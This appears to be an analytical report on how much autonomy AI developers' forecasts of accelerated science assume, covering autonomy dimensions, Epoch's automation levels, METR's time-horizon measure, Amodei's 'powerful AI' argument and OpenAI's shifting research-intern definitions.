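# How much autonomy AI developers' forecasts of faster science assume

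## The forecasts and five dimensions of autonomy

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, have forecast that AI will greatly speed up scientific research. All three expect AI systems to do some of that research without a person supervising every step, but how much is far less clear. The forecasts range from a detailed description of a system that works alone for weeks to a rough date for the end of disease, with almost no description of the system that would achieve it. People use "autonomous" for all of this, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecasts agree, or how close today's systems are to what they require.

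The most detailed forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after what he calls "powerful AI" first exists. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has two dated targets, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*: an AI assistant that can do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said on the American programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to cure most or all disease within about a decade.

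The forecasts specify different things. Hassabis gave a result and a rough date. OpenAI gave dates for a system but did not say how much faster research would then go. It wants the system mainly for AI research, so any gain for medicine or physics would come later and indirectly. Amodei gave a result and described the system that would produce it, which makes his assumptions the easiest to check. His figures amount to research running about ten times faster (50 years of progress in 5, or 100 in 10).

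### Five dimensions

Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing, correcting or approving it. Most of the systems in question are agents, which are AI models that take a request and act on it through a computer in many steps, such as writing code, running it and reading the output. An agent can have a lot of freedom in one respect and none in another, and five respects matter for the forecasts.

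*Task length* is the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time the AI system takes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses this measure when it defines its research intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes powerful AI as able to take on tasks "that take hours, days, or weeks to complete", but it is not obvious whether he means a person's time or the system's. The difference is large, because he also expects such a system to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If he means a person's time, the system would finish a 40-hour week of work in about four hours at most. If he means the system's time, a week-long task would take a person between about ten weeks and nearly two years.

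*Intervention* means a person correcting, redirecting or taking over from a system while it works. A system can finish long tasks and still need many interventions. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The number of interventions is also a crude measure, because telling an agent which folder a file is in counts the same as telling it that its hypothesis is hopeless.

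*Choice of goal* concerns who decides what to work on. A person may give an AI a hypothesis with the test already designed, a hypothesis alone, or only a field and a budget. At OpenAI in September 2026, people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning also made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced, but this may understate its importance, because a decision that takes one line to write can determine a year's work and thousands of lines of code.

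*Copies and speed* refers to how many instances of a system run at once and how fast each one works. Amodei expects millions of instances. A faster system shortens each project, while more copies allow more projects at once, or a bigger team on one project if the work divides well. Neither makes any single copy more independent.

*Physical reach* is what a system can get done outside a computer. Amodei describes powerful AI as having no body but being able to order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, so its reach is limited to what the laboratories and staff that take its orders can do. Biology research needs physical reach, but AI research mostly doesn't because its experiments are computer programs.

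AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, shows that a system can rate high on some of the five dimensions and low on others. It takes the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein and computes the three-dimensional shape into which the protein folds. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Working out one such shape by experiment could take a skilled person months or years, so AlphaFold rates very high on task length, although a prediction is not a measurement. It also completes each run without human intervention. But people make all the choices. They supply the sequence, judge whether the protein is worth studying, and decide what to do with the predicted shape. Few people would call AlphaFold an autonomous scientist, despite its enormous number of runs.

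Suppose a single copy of an agent works on a biologist's problem for a week, at an unremarkable speed, and writes to her once with a question. It chooses its own methods and decides which lines of inquiry to drop or take up. Its autonomy depends almost entirely on what it asks. If it asks where to find a dataset, it has in effect run the project. If it asks which of three findings deserves a follow-up, the biologist has made the decision that mattered. Counting interventions doesn't capture this difference, because there is one in each case.

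The dimensions also interact. One agent that sends a person one question a week is no burden, but a million such agents would send a million questions a week. A person who answers one question a minute for 40 hours a week answers 2,400, so answering them all would take more than 400 people working full time.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

No measure in common use covers all five dimensions. One six-step scale that comes up often first appeared in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. O\*NET is an American database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its entries are far too coarse for a single specialised job, so Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho drew up a finer list of over sixty AI research tasks, in six categories that range from deciding what to work on to communicating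 the findings. They then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it. The prefix "AL", for "automation level", comes from Anthropic's later use of the scale, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*.

One task on the list is monitoring a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Someone has to watch the run, catch faults as they emerge and fix them. The definitions below are Epoch's, illustrated with a hypothetical engineer.

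- AL0, not used. AI adds nothing. The engineer watches the run herself.
- AL1, marginal. AI is occasionally convenient for looking something up, brainstorming or polishing a write-up, but it changes neither how the work gets done nor who does it. The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means.
- AL2, assists. AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything. It writes a script that plots the warning signs, and the engineer checks the script and reads the plots.
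- AL3, collaborates. AI does large chunks under close human direction, and a person still makes the decisions and stitches the pieces together. It traces a fault through the logs when the engineer tells it to, and she chooses the remedy.
- AL4, leads. AI completes most of the task end to end from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The engineer asks it to keep the run healthy and signs off on its repairs.
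- AL5, autonomous. AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The engineer learns of the fault afterwards, if at all.

Moving from AL4 to AL5 removes the need for human approval. Anthropic's version of AL5 is stricter than Epoch's. Epoch's rubric permits a "little" human involvement, but Anthropic's has no human in the loop, meaning that no person has to choose, check or approve a step before the work continues. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes what that would involve: the system identifies a problem, determines what work is needed, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it. Anthropic's version also makes choosing the goal part of AL5, whereas Epoch treats deciding what to work on as a separate category of tasks with its own ratings. Under Epoch's rubric, AI could therefore reach AL5 at monitoring runs and AL1 at deciding what to train.

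The scale does not measure task length, so a ten-minute repair and a month-long project can both be rated AL4. It also does not measure how many copies of an AI are working or how fast they work. The list includes little physical work because it covers AI research; a version for biology would need entries for growing cells and handling samples. Epoch AI concedes that the ratings are "quite subjective" and presents the newsletter in which they appeared as its authors' opinions, not necessarily Epoch AI's.

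The authors also raise a deeper difficulty, which is that their list describes research as people do it now. AI systems may not need some of these tasks, such as writing summary memos, if they can share findings another way, and they may make progress by methods that look nothing like present research. Nobody knows which of the sixty-odd tasks AI would have to take over before research sped up dramatically. An average across the list could therefore rise for years while people still had to do the one task that limits the pace of research.

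### METR's time horizon

The other common measure is task length. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates what AI models can do. METR introduced it in a 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, because models master each new test so quickly that no single test can show progress over several years. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks that span a very wide range of difficulty. One has 66 small steps from software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research-engineering problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours. METR put all the tasks on one scale by measuring each task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs to complete it.

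METR then runs an AI model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a task takes a person, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$ the fraction comes to one half, so $h$ is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR also reports a horizon for 80% success. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for $t$ gives $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, which for $\beta = 1$ is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a horizon of twelve hours at 50% would then have one of three hours at 80%, and anyone who quotes a horizon without the success rate has left out a good part of the result.

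A time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and a model may finish them much sooner. Even AI companies blur this distinction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which reads as a claim about how long the model can keep working, but METR was measuring tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

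The tasks used to measure the time horizon limit what can be concluded from it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that they are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In real workplaces, tasks depend on each other and on other people, the goal may change partway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the finished work was any good. Epoch AI makes a similar criticism about research, where adjusting a small, old language model differs from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion of success. By design, the time horizon does not measure choice of goal, since METR sets every task, or intervention, since the model works alone. It therefore doesn't show how much further the model would get with one good piece of advice.

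The estimates are also imprecise at the upper end. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit.

How useful a 50% success rate is depends on how easily results can be checked in a given science. A mathematician with proof-checking software can let a model fail nine times and keep the tenth attempt. A scientist who has to grow a cell culture to check each answer can tolerate fewer failures.

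### Capability, permission and requirement

Much of the confusion over these forecasts comes from conflating what a system can do, what its owners let it do, and what it would have to do for a forecast to come true.

A developer can restrict the use of a model whose capabilities have not changed. In August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and it restricted work with Astra to more secure research environments. Astra was as capable as before, but over the next week the computing power going to Astra-class models, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, fell by a further 59.2 percent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, whose increased use offset about 85 percent of the fall, so the restriction had little effect on the total.

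Epoch's levels describe how AI is used in practice, which depends on both what the model can do and what the company allows it to do. If a company rates a task AL4 and not AL5, the model may be unable to finish without help, or the company may require a person to sign off, and the rating does not distinguish between the two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out separate measures for the share of AI research that AI performs and for how well the company oversees its agents. This helps, but the first measure still cannot show why a person remains involved. METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring capability alone, at least for the kind of task METR can test.

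A forecast may require less than full autonomy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to a summary by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If both findings hold, the pace of development can double while people still do the most important work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the findings are hard to check. A doubling is also much less than the tenfold gain that Amodei expects in biology, where experiments take place in laboratories and in patients.

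The distinction between permission and capability also helps reconcile statements that look contradictory. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that works "under human supervision". Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, envisions systems that work indefinitely and coherently, "a whole research lab in a data center". One system could fit both descriptions, because supervision concerns what it is permitted to do and endurance concerns what it is able to do. It is less certain that anyone could meaningfully supervise an entire laboratory of such systems.

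The table shows what the headline forecasts require on each dimension. "Stated" means the company or its leader described the requirement, "implied" means it follows from the description or the promised result, and "not said" means it is left open. Some entries are judgement calls. For example, Amodei writes of a system that people give tasks to, which implies that people choose the goals, but a task as broad as finding a cure for a disease would leave nearly every scientific question to the system. The column for Hassabis is mostly empty because he forecast an outcome. The gaps don't mean that his forecast requires little autonomy.

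| Dimension | A century of biology in a decade | Research intern | Automated researcher | Cures for most or all disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | Stated: hours, days or weeks | Stated: includes tasks of a few days | Implied: longer than the intern's | Not said |
| Intervention | Stated: system asks for clarification when necessary | Stated: human direction | Stated: human supervision | Not said |
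| Choice of goal | Implied: people give the tasks | Stated: people set the priorities | Implied: people keep some say | Not said |
| Copies and speed | Stated: millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | Not said | Implied: many systems at once | Not said |
| Physical reach | Stated: no body, but directs experiments | Implied: computer work only | Implied: computer work only | Implied: laboratories and patients |

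## Anthropic's "powerful AI" and a century of biology in a decade

Amodei's is the only one of these forecasts that comes with an argument for the size of the speedup. He published it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about how the world might look if AI development goes well. He calls his predictions guesses and says they could very easily be wrong. But he states when the 5 to 10 years of faster progress begin, what kind of AI system starts them, and why he expects biology to go about ten times faster rather than twice or a thousand times. This lets a reader work out how much unsupervised AI work he assumes at each step.

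### Six properties of powerful AI

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" because he finds the more common term, "artificial general intelligence", imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. He defines powerful AI as a model with six properties. The right-hand column matches each property to the dimensions of autonomy.

| Property | Amodei's description | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology and programming | None directly |
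| Interfaces | Everything a person working remotely has, including video, mouse, keyboard and internet, with more skill than the best humans | Physical reach, through orders and instructions to people |
| Independent work | Takes tasks of "hours, days, or weeks" and does them "autonomously", asking for clarification as necessary | Task length and intervention |
| Control of equipment | No body, but control of existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Physical reach |
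| Number and speed | Millions of instances, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Copies and speed |
| Cooperation | Copies work separately on unrelated tasks, or together as human colleagues would | Copies and speed |

Amodei's description of powerful AI includes autonomy as well as intelligence. A model could be smarter than any Nobel laureate and still only answer one question at a time, so he adds that powerful AI "does not just passively answer questions".

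Amodei thought AI already had only one of these properties in 2024, which was speed. Systems at the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty, which he estimated was 10 to 100 times human speed. He projected the millions of copies from the size he expected computer clusters to reach by about 2027.

None of the six properties covers choice of goal.

### What the definition leaves open

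Amodei writes that powerful AI "can be given tasks" and goes off and does them the way a smart employee would. He does not say who gives the tasks or how broad they are. His definition fits both a laboratory technician, who is given a protocol to follow, and a research director, who is given a budget and reports back once a year.

"As necessary" is also vague about how often the system would ask for clarification. Suppose a good employee asks one question per eight-hour day. At 10 to 100 times human speed, eight hours of work takes between 5 and 48 minutes, so a system with the same habits would send its supervisor a question at least every 48 minutes, day and night. If the supervisor answers the next morning, the system spends nearly all its time waiting. To avoid this, it would have to need much less clarification than an employee does, or have other work to do while it waits.

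Amodei gives no success rate either. He says the system is more skilled than the most capable humans, which suggests that it is at least as reliable as they are. Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. A system that gets each day's work right 90% of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, would complete a five-day task 59% of the time and a twenty-day task 12% of the time. A system that notices and repairs its own errors would do far better, so a definition that includes week-long tasks implies a good deal of self-correction.

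It has become somewhat clearer since 2024 whether the hours, days and weeks in Amodei's definition of powerful AI are a person's working time or the system's. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four human hours of work with 50% reliability as a sign of progress since the first essay. If he measures progress toward powerful AI in human time, he probably means the weeks in his definition as human time too, although he never says so.

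It is also unclear whether all six properties must hold before the 5 to 10 years start. Amodei calls his definition the threshold at which "the 5-10 year clock starts counting" and lists the properties without ranking them, so presumably all six must hold. But "most relevant fields" is vague. A model might overtake the best mathematicians and programmers years before it overtakes the best biologists, and a forecast about biology depends on when it overtakes the biologists. In *The Adolescence of Technology* Amodei grants that models have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but he thinks they are improving fairly evenly, so the differences may not matter in the end. If he is wrong, there will be no clear date to count from, and people could disagree in 2036 about whether the forecast had failed or the period had only just started.

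### Ten times as many discoveries

Amodei believes that biology advances mainly through a tiny number of discoveries. He estimates that there is about one a year and that together they drive more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes; optogenetics, which uses light to make neurons fire; and CAR-T, a therapy in which doctors remove immune cells from the body and reprogramme them to attack a disease. He also counts a few ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

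Both numbers are his impressions from working in biology and neuroscience before AI, and he offers no count to support them. In the same passage he attributes most of our basic understanding of biology to "a few discoveries per decade", which is fewer than one a year. This discrepancy indicates how loose the estimates are, though it doesn't affect a tenfold ratio.

He then argues that these discoveries depend more on talent than on resources. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects were often small ones that few people thought promising, rather than massively funded programmes.

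The CRISPR delay is good evidence, because the crucial fact was available but nobody had seen how to use it. The other evidence is weaker. A researcher who makes one great discovery then attracts money, students and equipment, so repeated success would also be expected if resources mattered. Lists of great discoveries leave out the scrappy projects that led nowhere, so nobody knows how many such projects it takes to produce one CRISPR.

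Amodei's next premise is that many discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on earlier ones for tools or knowledge, so scientists could pursue many of them at once. He suspects that hundreds could be made if researchers were smarter and better at connecting existing biological knowledge. He guesses that enough such talent could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. On his figures, that means ten major discoveries a year, or 50 to 100 over the whole period.

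Ten times the major discoveries is not automatically ten times the progress. Let $s$ be the share of progress that comes from major discoveries. If AI multiplies their rate by ten and the rest of biology carries on as before, overall progress speeds up by a factor of

$$10s + (1 - s)$$

For $s = 0.5$ the factor is 5.5, and a century of progress takes about 18 years. Amodei gets a factor of ten by claiming that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" the major discoveries, which amounts to setting $s$ close to 1. But AI would also have to speed up the work that follows a discovery. He says himself that CRISPR needed constant improvement after its invention, to reach particular cell types and to edit the wrong gene less often, before doctors could use it safely on people.

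The argument also implies that the AI would need some say in choosing goals. If scientists overlooked a use for CRISPR for 25 years and gave the inventor of mRNA vaccines too little support, then part of what they lacked was judgement about what was worth doing. An AI that worked only on the tasks scientists gave it would miss the same opportunities, however clever it was. To find the discoveries that people have been missing, it would have to propose projects that experts consider unpromising, and somebody would have to let it pursue them.

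### Why not a century in a year

Economists ask what an extra worker or machine adds when something else is in short supply. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence and lists five factors that could limit progress once intelligence is plentiful.

- *Speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, people take time to reply, and many experiments have to come one after another because each builds on the last.
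- *Need for data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Smarter physicists would have the same problem.
- *Intrinsic complexity.* In a chaotic system small errors grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- *Constraints from humans.* These include laws, such as the rules on clinical trials, as well as people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
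- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei considers data, complexity and the speed of the physical world the main limits in biology, and thinks human constraints matter later, in clinical trials. The problem with data is more often quality than quantity. A large survey of the proteins in a tissue sample, the kind of data Amodei once collected himself, may not show which cells the proteins came from or what those cells were doing at the time. He expects AI to get round some of these limits eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

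These limits explain why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in 10 and 100 years in one are both a hundredfold speedup. One year may be too short to finish a single project. If a project needs $n$ rounds of experiments in sequence, and each round lasts at least a time $\ell$, the project takes at least $n\ell$, no matter how many copies of an AI work on it. Six rounds of four months each take two years. More copies would allow thousands of such projects to run in parallel, but none would finish within the first year. A century of progress in one year would also require many things to work at the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes and laboratories.

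So his tenfold speedup comes largely from running more projects at once. Each project gets shorter only to the extent that better-designed experiments let scientists skip a round or learn more from each round.

### The virtual biologist

Many biologists have long doubted that AI could do much about limits of this kind. Amodei summarises their view as "garbage in, garbage out". They think AI may analyse data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality. He agrees that data is a limit, but thinks they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He describes powerful AI as a "virtual biologist" that would design experiments, run them by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, and invent new methods of measurement. He says the most common misconception about his view is that he means AI "as merely a tool to analyze data".

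His tenfold figure depends on this. Suppose analysis takes up a fifth of the human work in a typical project. An AI that did all of it instantly would let the same staff run only a quarter more projects. To run ten times as many, they would need AI to take over nine tenths of the human work on each one, and much of that is hands-on lab work.

The virtual biologist also has more say over goals than the smart employee in the definition, who waits for tasks and asks for clarification. Amodei compares it to a principal investigator, the scientist who heads a laboratory, telling graduate students which experiments to run. Principal investigators usually decide what their laboratory studies. The biology argument therefore assumes considerably more autonomy than the definition does, though both describe the same system. Someone could still choose the disease and the budget, as a funding agency does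 now, but the AI would make nearly all the scientific decisions.

Amodei's main evidence, however, comes from the sort of tool he says he is not talking about. He cites AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, another Google DeepMind system for work on proteins, which solved important problems much better than people had after decades of careful physical modelling. He calls this a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". It is a fair proof that better computation can transform a problem that people have already chosen and defined, but it is little evidence that AI can choose the problem or design the experiment that supplies the missing data. Amodei also suggests that general AI systems could help to build more specialised tools like AlphaFold, but that is a much smaller claim than that AI could work as a virtual biologist.

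A closer match may have appeared in September 2026. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported Amodei's forecast and that Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes. If it proves useful, it will belong on the same list as CRISPR. How close the match is depends on how much of the work Claude did, and choosing where to look would count for more than sifting data people had already collected.

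### Objections and replies

Drug makers are among the most skeptical of these predictions. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called them "complete BS", according to NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?*. He said his company had evaluated around 50 AI companies across 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a working drug. Amodei distinguishes between AI as a tool and AI as a virtual biologist, so he could reply that those companies did not have powerful AI and that his forecast starts only when somebody does. Results from before then therefore can't count as evidence for or against his forecast.

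Industry executives also point out that laboratory work, animal testing and clinical trials make up much of the 10 to 12 years it takes to develop a drug. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. By June 2026 he was more worried, warning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that without reform a flood of new drug candidates would "simply jam or overload" the approval system.

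NDTV Profit reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the cardiologist Eric Topol question whether current AI systems understand biology and reason about causes well enough to deliver major breakthroughs consistently. Amodei could accept this about current systems without changing his essay, because his definition of powerful AI assumes a model that is better than a Nobel laureate at biology. The disagreement is then about whether and when such a model will exist, a question he set aside in 2024 to discuss what would follow. He also has a partial answer to the doubt about causal reasoning, since a virtual biologist would learn about causes as human biologists do, by running experiments that change one thing and observing the effect.

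A more general doubt is that real-world data and social factors already set the pace of progress, so extra intelligence would add very little. Amodei attributes this view to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias, though he doubts that either fully holds it. He answers that he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress, especially if they could make things happen in the world as well as analyse it. Few would dispute that such problems exist, but the disagreement is over how much of medicine consists of them, and his only evidence on that is the CRISPR-like cases. His answer is also much weaker if the group cannot act in the physical world.

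A reader on the forum LessWrong complained, in the thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, that Amodei gives no reason why AI should stop at the level of the best humans instead of becoming radically smarter. If it didn't stop there, a tenfold speedup might be far too low an estimate. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, which the thread also quotes. He expects that powerful AI will probably be used to build still more powerful AI, but that each further gain in intelligence will help science less because the other limits remain. This is at least consistent with his use of those limits to rule out a century of progress in one year.

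### How the forecast has changed since 2024

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated the six properties almost word for word, but he now wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away. He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses in about 2027, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He was less consistent about speed, writing that AI systems "can operate hundreds of times faster than humans" but, in the same sentence, giving the country only ten cognitive actions for each human one. He also widened his forecast from a century of biology in a decade to a century of "scientific and economic progress" in the same time, without a new argument for the wider claim.

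In 2026 Amodei also gave AI a larger part in building its own successors than he had in 2024, when the subject took up a footnote. He wrote that Anthropic might be only one to two years from the point at which one generation of AI "autonomously builds the next". This is consistent with the footnote, which was about how much smarter AI would help other sciences. It adds an assumption about autonomy that the biology argument did not have, but the assumption affects only how soon the 5 to 10 years begin, so somebody could reject it and still accept the tenfold argument with a later start.

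In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expected powerful AI if AI kept improving with more computing power for "only a year or two longer". The imagined country had grown to 100 million members, with 10 million working on general scientific advancement. He did not repeat the 5-to-10-year figure, but he suggested that AI simulation might soon replace some slow experiments in drug testing, such as toxicity tests in several animal species. That would shorten individual projects, whereas the 2024 argument relied mostly on increasing their number.

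Amodei's later forecasts left out the original starting point, the arrival of powerful AI. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". He went further in November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted that the original timeline had depended on powerful AI emerging.

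The last column of the table is arithmetic, and takes "a decade" in the January version to run from the arrival of powerful AI.

| Date | Forecast | Counted from | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 | Powerful AI, perhaps as early as 2026 | 2031 to 2036 at the earliest |
| January 2026 | A century of scientific and economic progress in a decade | Powerful AI, perhaps 1 to 2 years away | 2037 or 2038 at the earliest |
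| June 2026 | No figure given | Powerful AI, likely in a year or two if trends hold | 2032 to 2038, using the 2024 figure |
| September 2026 | AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years | The date of writing | 2031 to 2036 |
| November 2026 | Four groups of diseases "relics of the past" in under a decade | The date of the video | Before late 2036 |

The September dates match the most optimistic ones from 2024. Amodei doesn't explain why. He may think that powerful AI has almost arrived, or that weaker systems are already speeding up medicine enough for the period to have begun, or he may have shortened the claim for an opening paragraph. On his June estimate, the period would end between 2032 and 2038. The slowdown he called for in September could push that back further. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes him asking for an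 "extra year or two".

The promised result has changed along with the dates. In 2024 Amodei's expectations differed across the four groups of diseases. He thought that most mental illness could probably be cured, and that doctors could prevent Alzheimer's but might find existing damage very hard to reverse. For heart disease he promised only better treatment. He thought cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more, with some rare and difficult cancers remaining. He based this on death rates that had been falling by about 2% a year. But a fall of 2% a year comes to 87% over a century, and would take nearly 150 years to reach 95%. So even a century of progress in ten years would fall short of the reduction he thought possible in 2024, and well short of what "relics of the past" suggests.

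The versions also differ in how much autonomy they assume. In a *60 Minutes* interview before the investor video, Amodei tied the tenfold pace to AI working with top scientists, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). Scientists working with such an AI could still choose the questions and judge the results. The virtual biologist of the 2024 essay would perform, direct and improve "nearly everything biologists do", and Amodei has published an argument for the tenfold figure only for that system.

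## OpenAI's "research intern" and "automated researcher"

OpenAI set target dates of September 2026 for its research intern and March 2028 for its automated researcher. It has described the systems in several ways since announcing them, and some descriptions require much more independence than others. The targets therefore may not be easier to check than Amodei's forecast, despite their specific dates. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had built the research intern on time. Whether it had depends on which description one uses, and the same problem will arise with the automated researcher in 2028.

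### The wording since October 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced both targets in a livestream on 28 October 2025, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI*. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. He wanted a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", or a "fully automated AI researcher", by March 2028. Altman described the targets more vaguely. He thought it plausible that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, and he admitted that the company had missed goals "miserably" before.

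This first version described the intern by its effect on OpenAI's staff, so an assistant that needed attention every ten minutes would have qualified if it made them faster. Pachocki did not say how long the intern's tasks would be, but he estimated that the models of the time could do tasks that take people about five hours. Harvey, reporting on the livestream in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025), called this a "five-hour thinking window", which confuses the time people need for a task with the time the model spends thinking.

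Altman said on the livestream that it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of artificial general intelligence that satisfied everyone. Neither he nor Pachocki gave a testable definition that day.

By March 2026 OpenAI was planning a more independent intern. Heaven reported that it would be "an autonomous AI research intern" that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself, and Pachocki now said it would do tasks that would take a person a few days. The plan for 2028 had also grown, to a system of many agents working on problems too large or complex for people. Pachocki still wanted people "in charge and setting the goals".

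In an April podcast, published as an edited transcript by The Transcript Desk (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), Pachocki said the two systems differ in how long they can work autonomously and how specific their instructions have to be. An intern would need to be given a specific idea for improving a model or a specific change to the way researchers run a test. He did not expect any system that year to carry out an instruction like "Go solve alignment", alignment being the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also said that anyone who wanted to build something larger with an intern would have to supervise it and work out which pieces fit together.

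This is the clearest account anyone at OpenAI has given of the difference, although it changes what is being measured. In March Pachocki measured the intern's tasks by how long they would take a person, and in April he talked about how long the system itself could keep working.

In June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* described the 2028 target more cautiously, saying that by then the company might have "a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". In September, OpenAI said it had reached its intern goal and defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

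| Date | Research intern | Automated researcher | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Assistant that makes researchers faster | Delivers larger projects autonomously | Low for the intern, high for the researcher |
| March 2026 | "Autonomous", on specific problems that would take a person a few days | Many agents, on problems too large for people, who set the goals | Higher for both |
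| April 2026 | Carries out a specific technical idea | Works for longer on vaguer instructions | Clearer for both |
| June 2026 | No new wording | Does "a significant fraction" of research alongside people | Lower for the researcher |
| September 2026 | Well-defined tasks, under human direction | Works under human supervision | Lower for the intern, unclear for the researcher |

Parts of the definition OpenAI used when it declared success are consistent with Pachocki's earlier statements. He had mentioned tasks of a few days in March, and "well-defined" fits the examples he gave in April. But the definition replaced "autonomous" with "under human direction", and it no longer required the intern to speed up OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI treated any speedup as a separate matter, and offered usage figures and the "broader impression" of many of its staff that the tools were helping.

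### Hard cases for the intern

The September definition includes no success rate, no limit on human help, and no rule for who judges the result, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement about particular cases.

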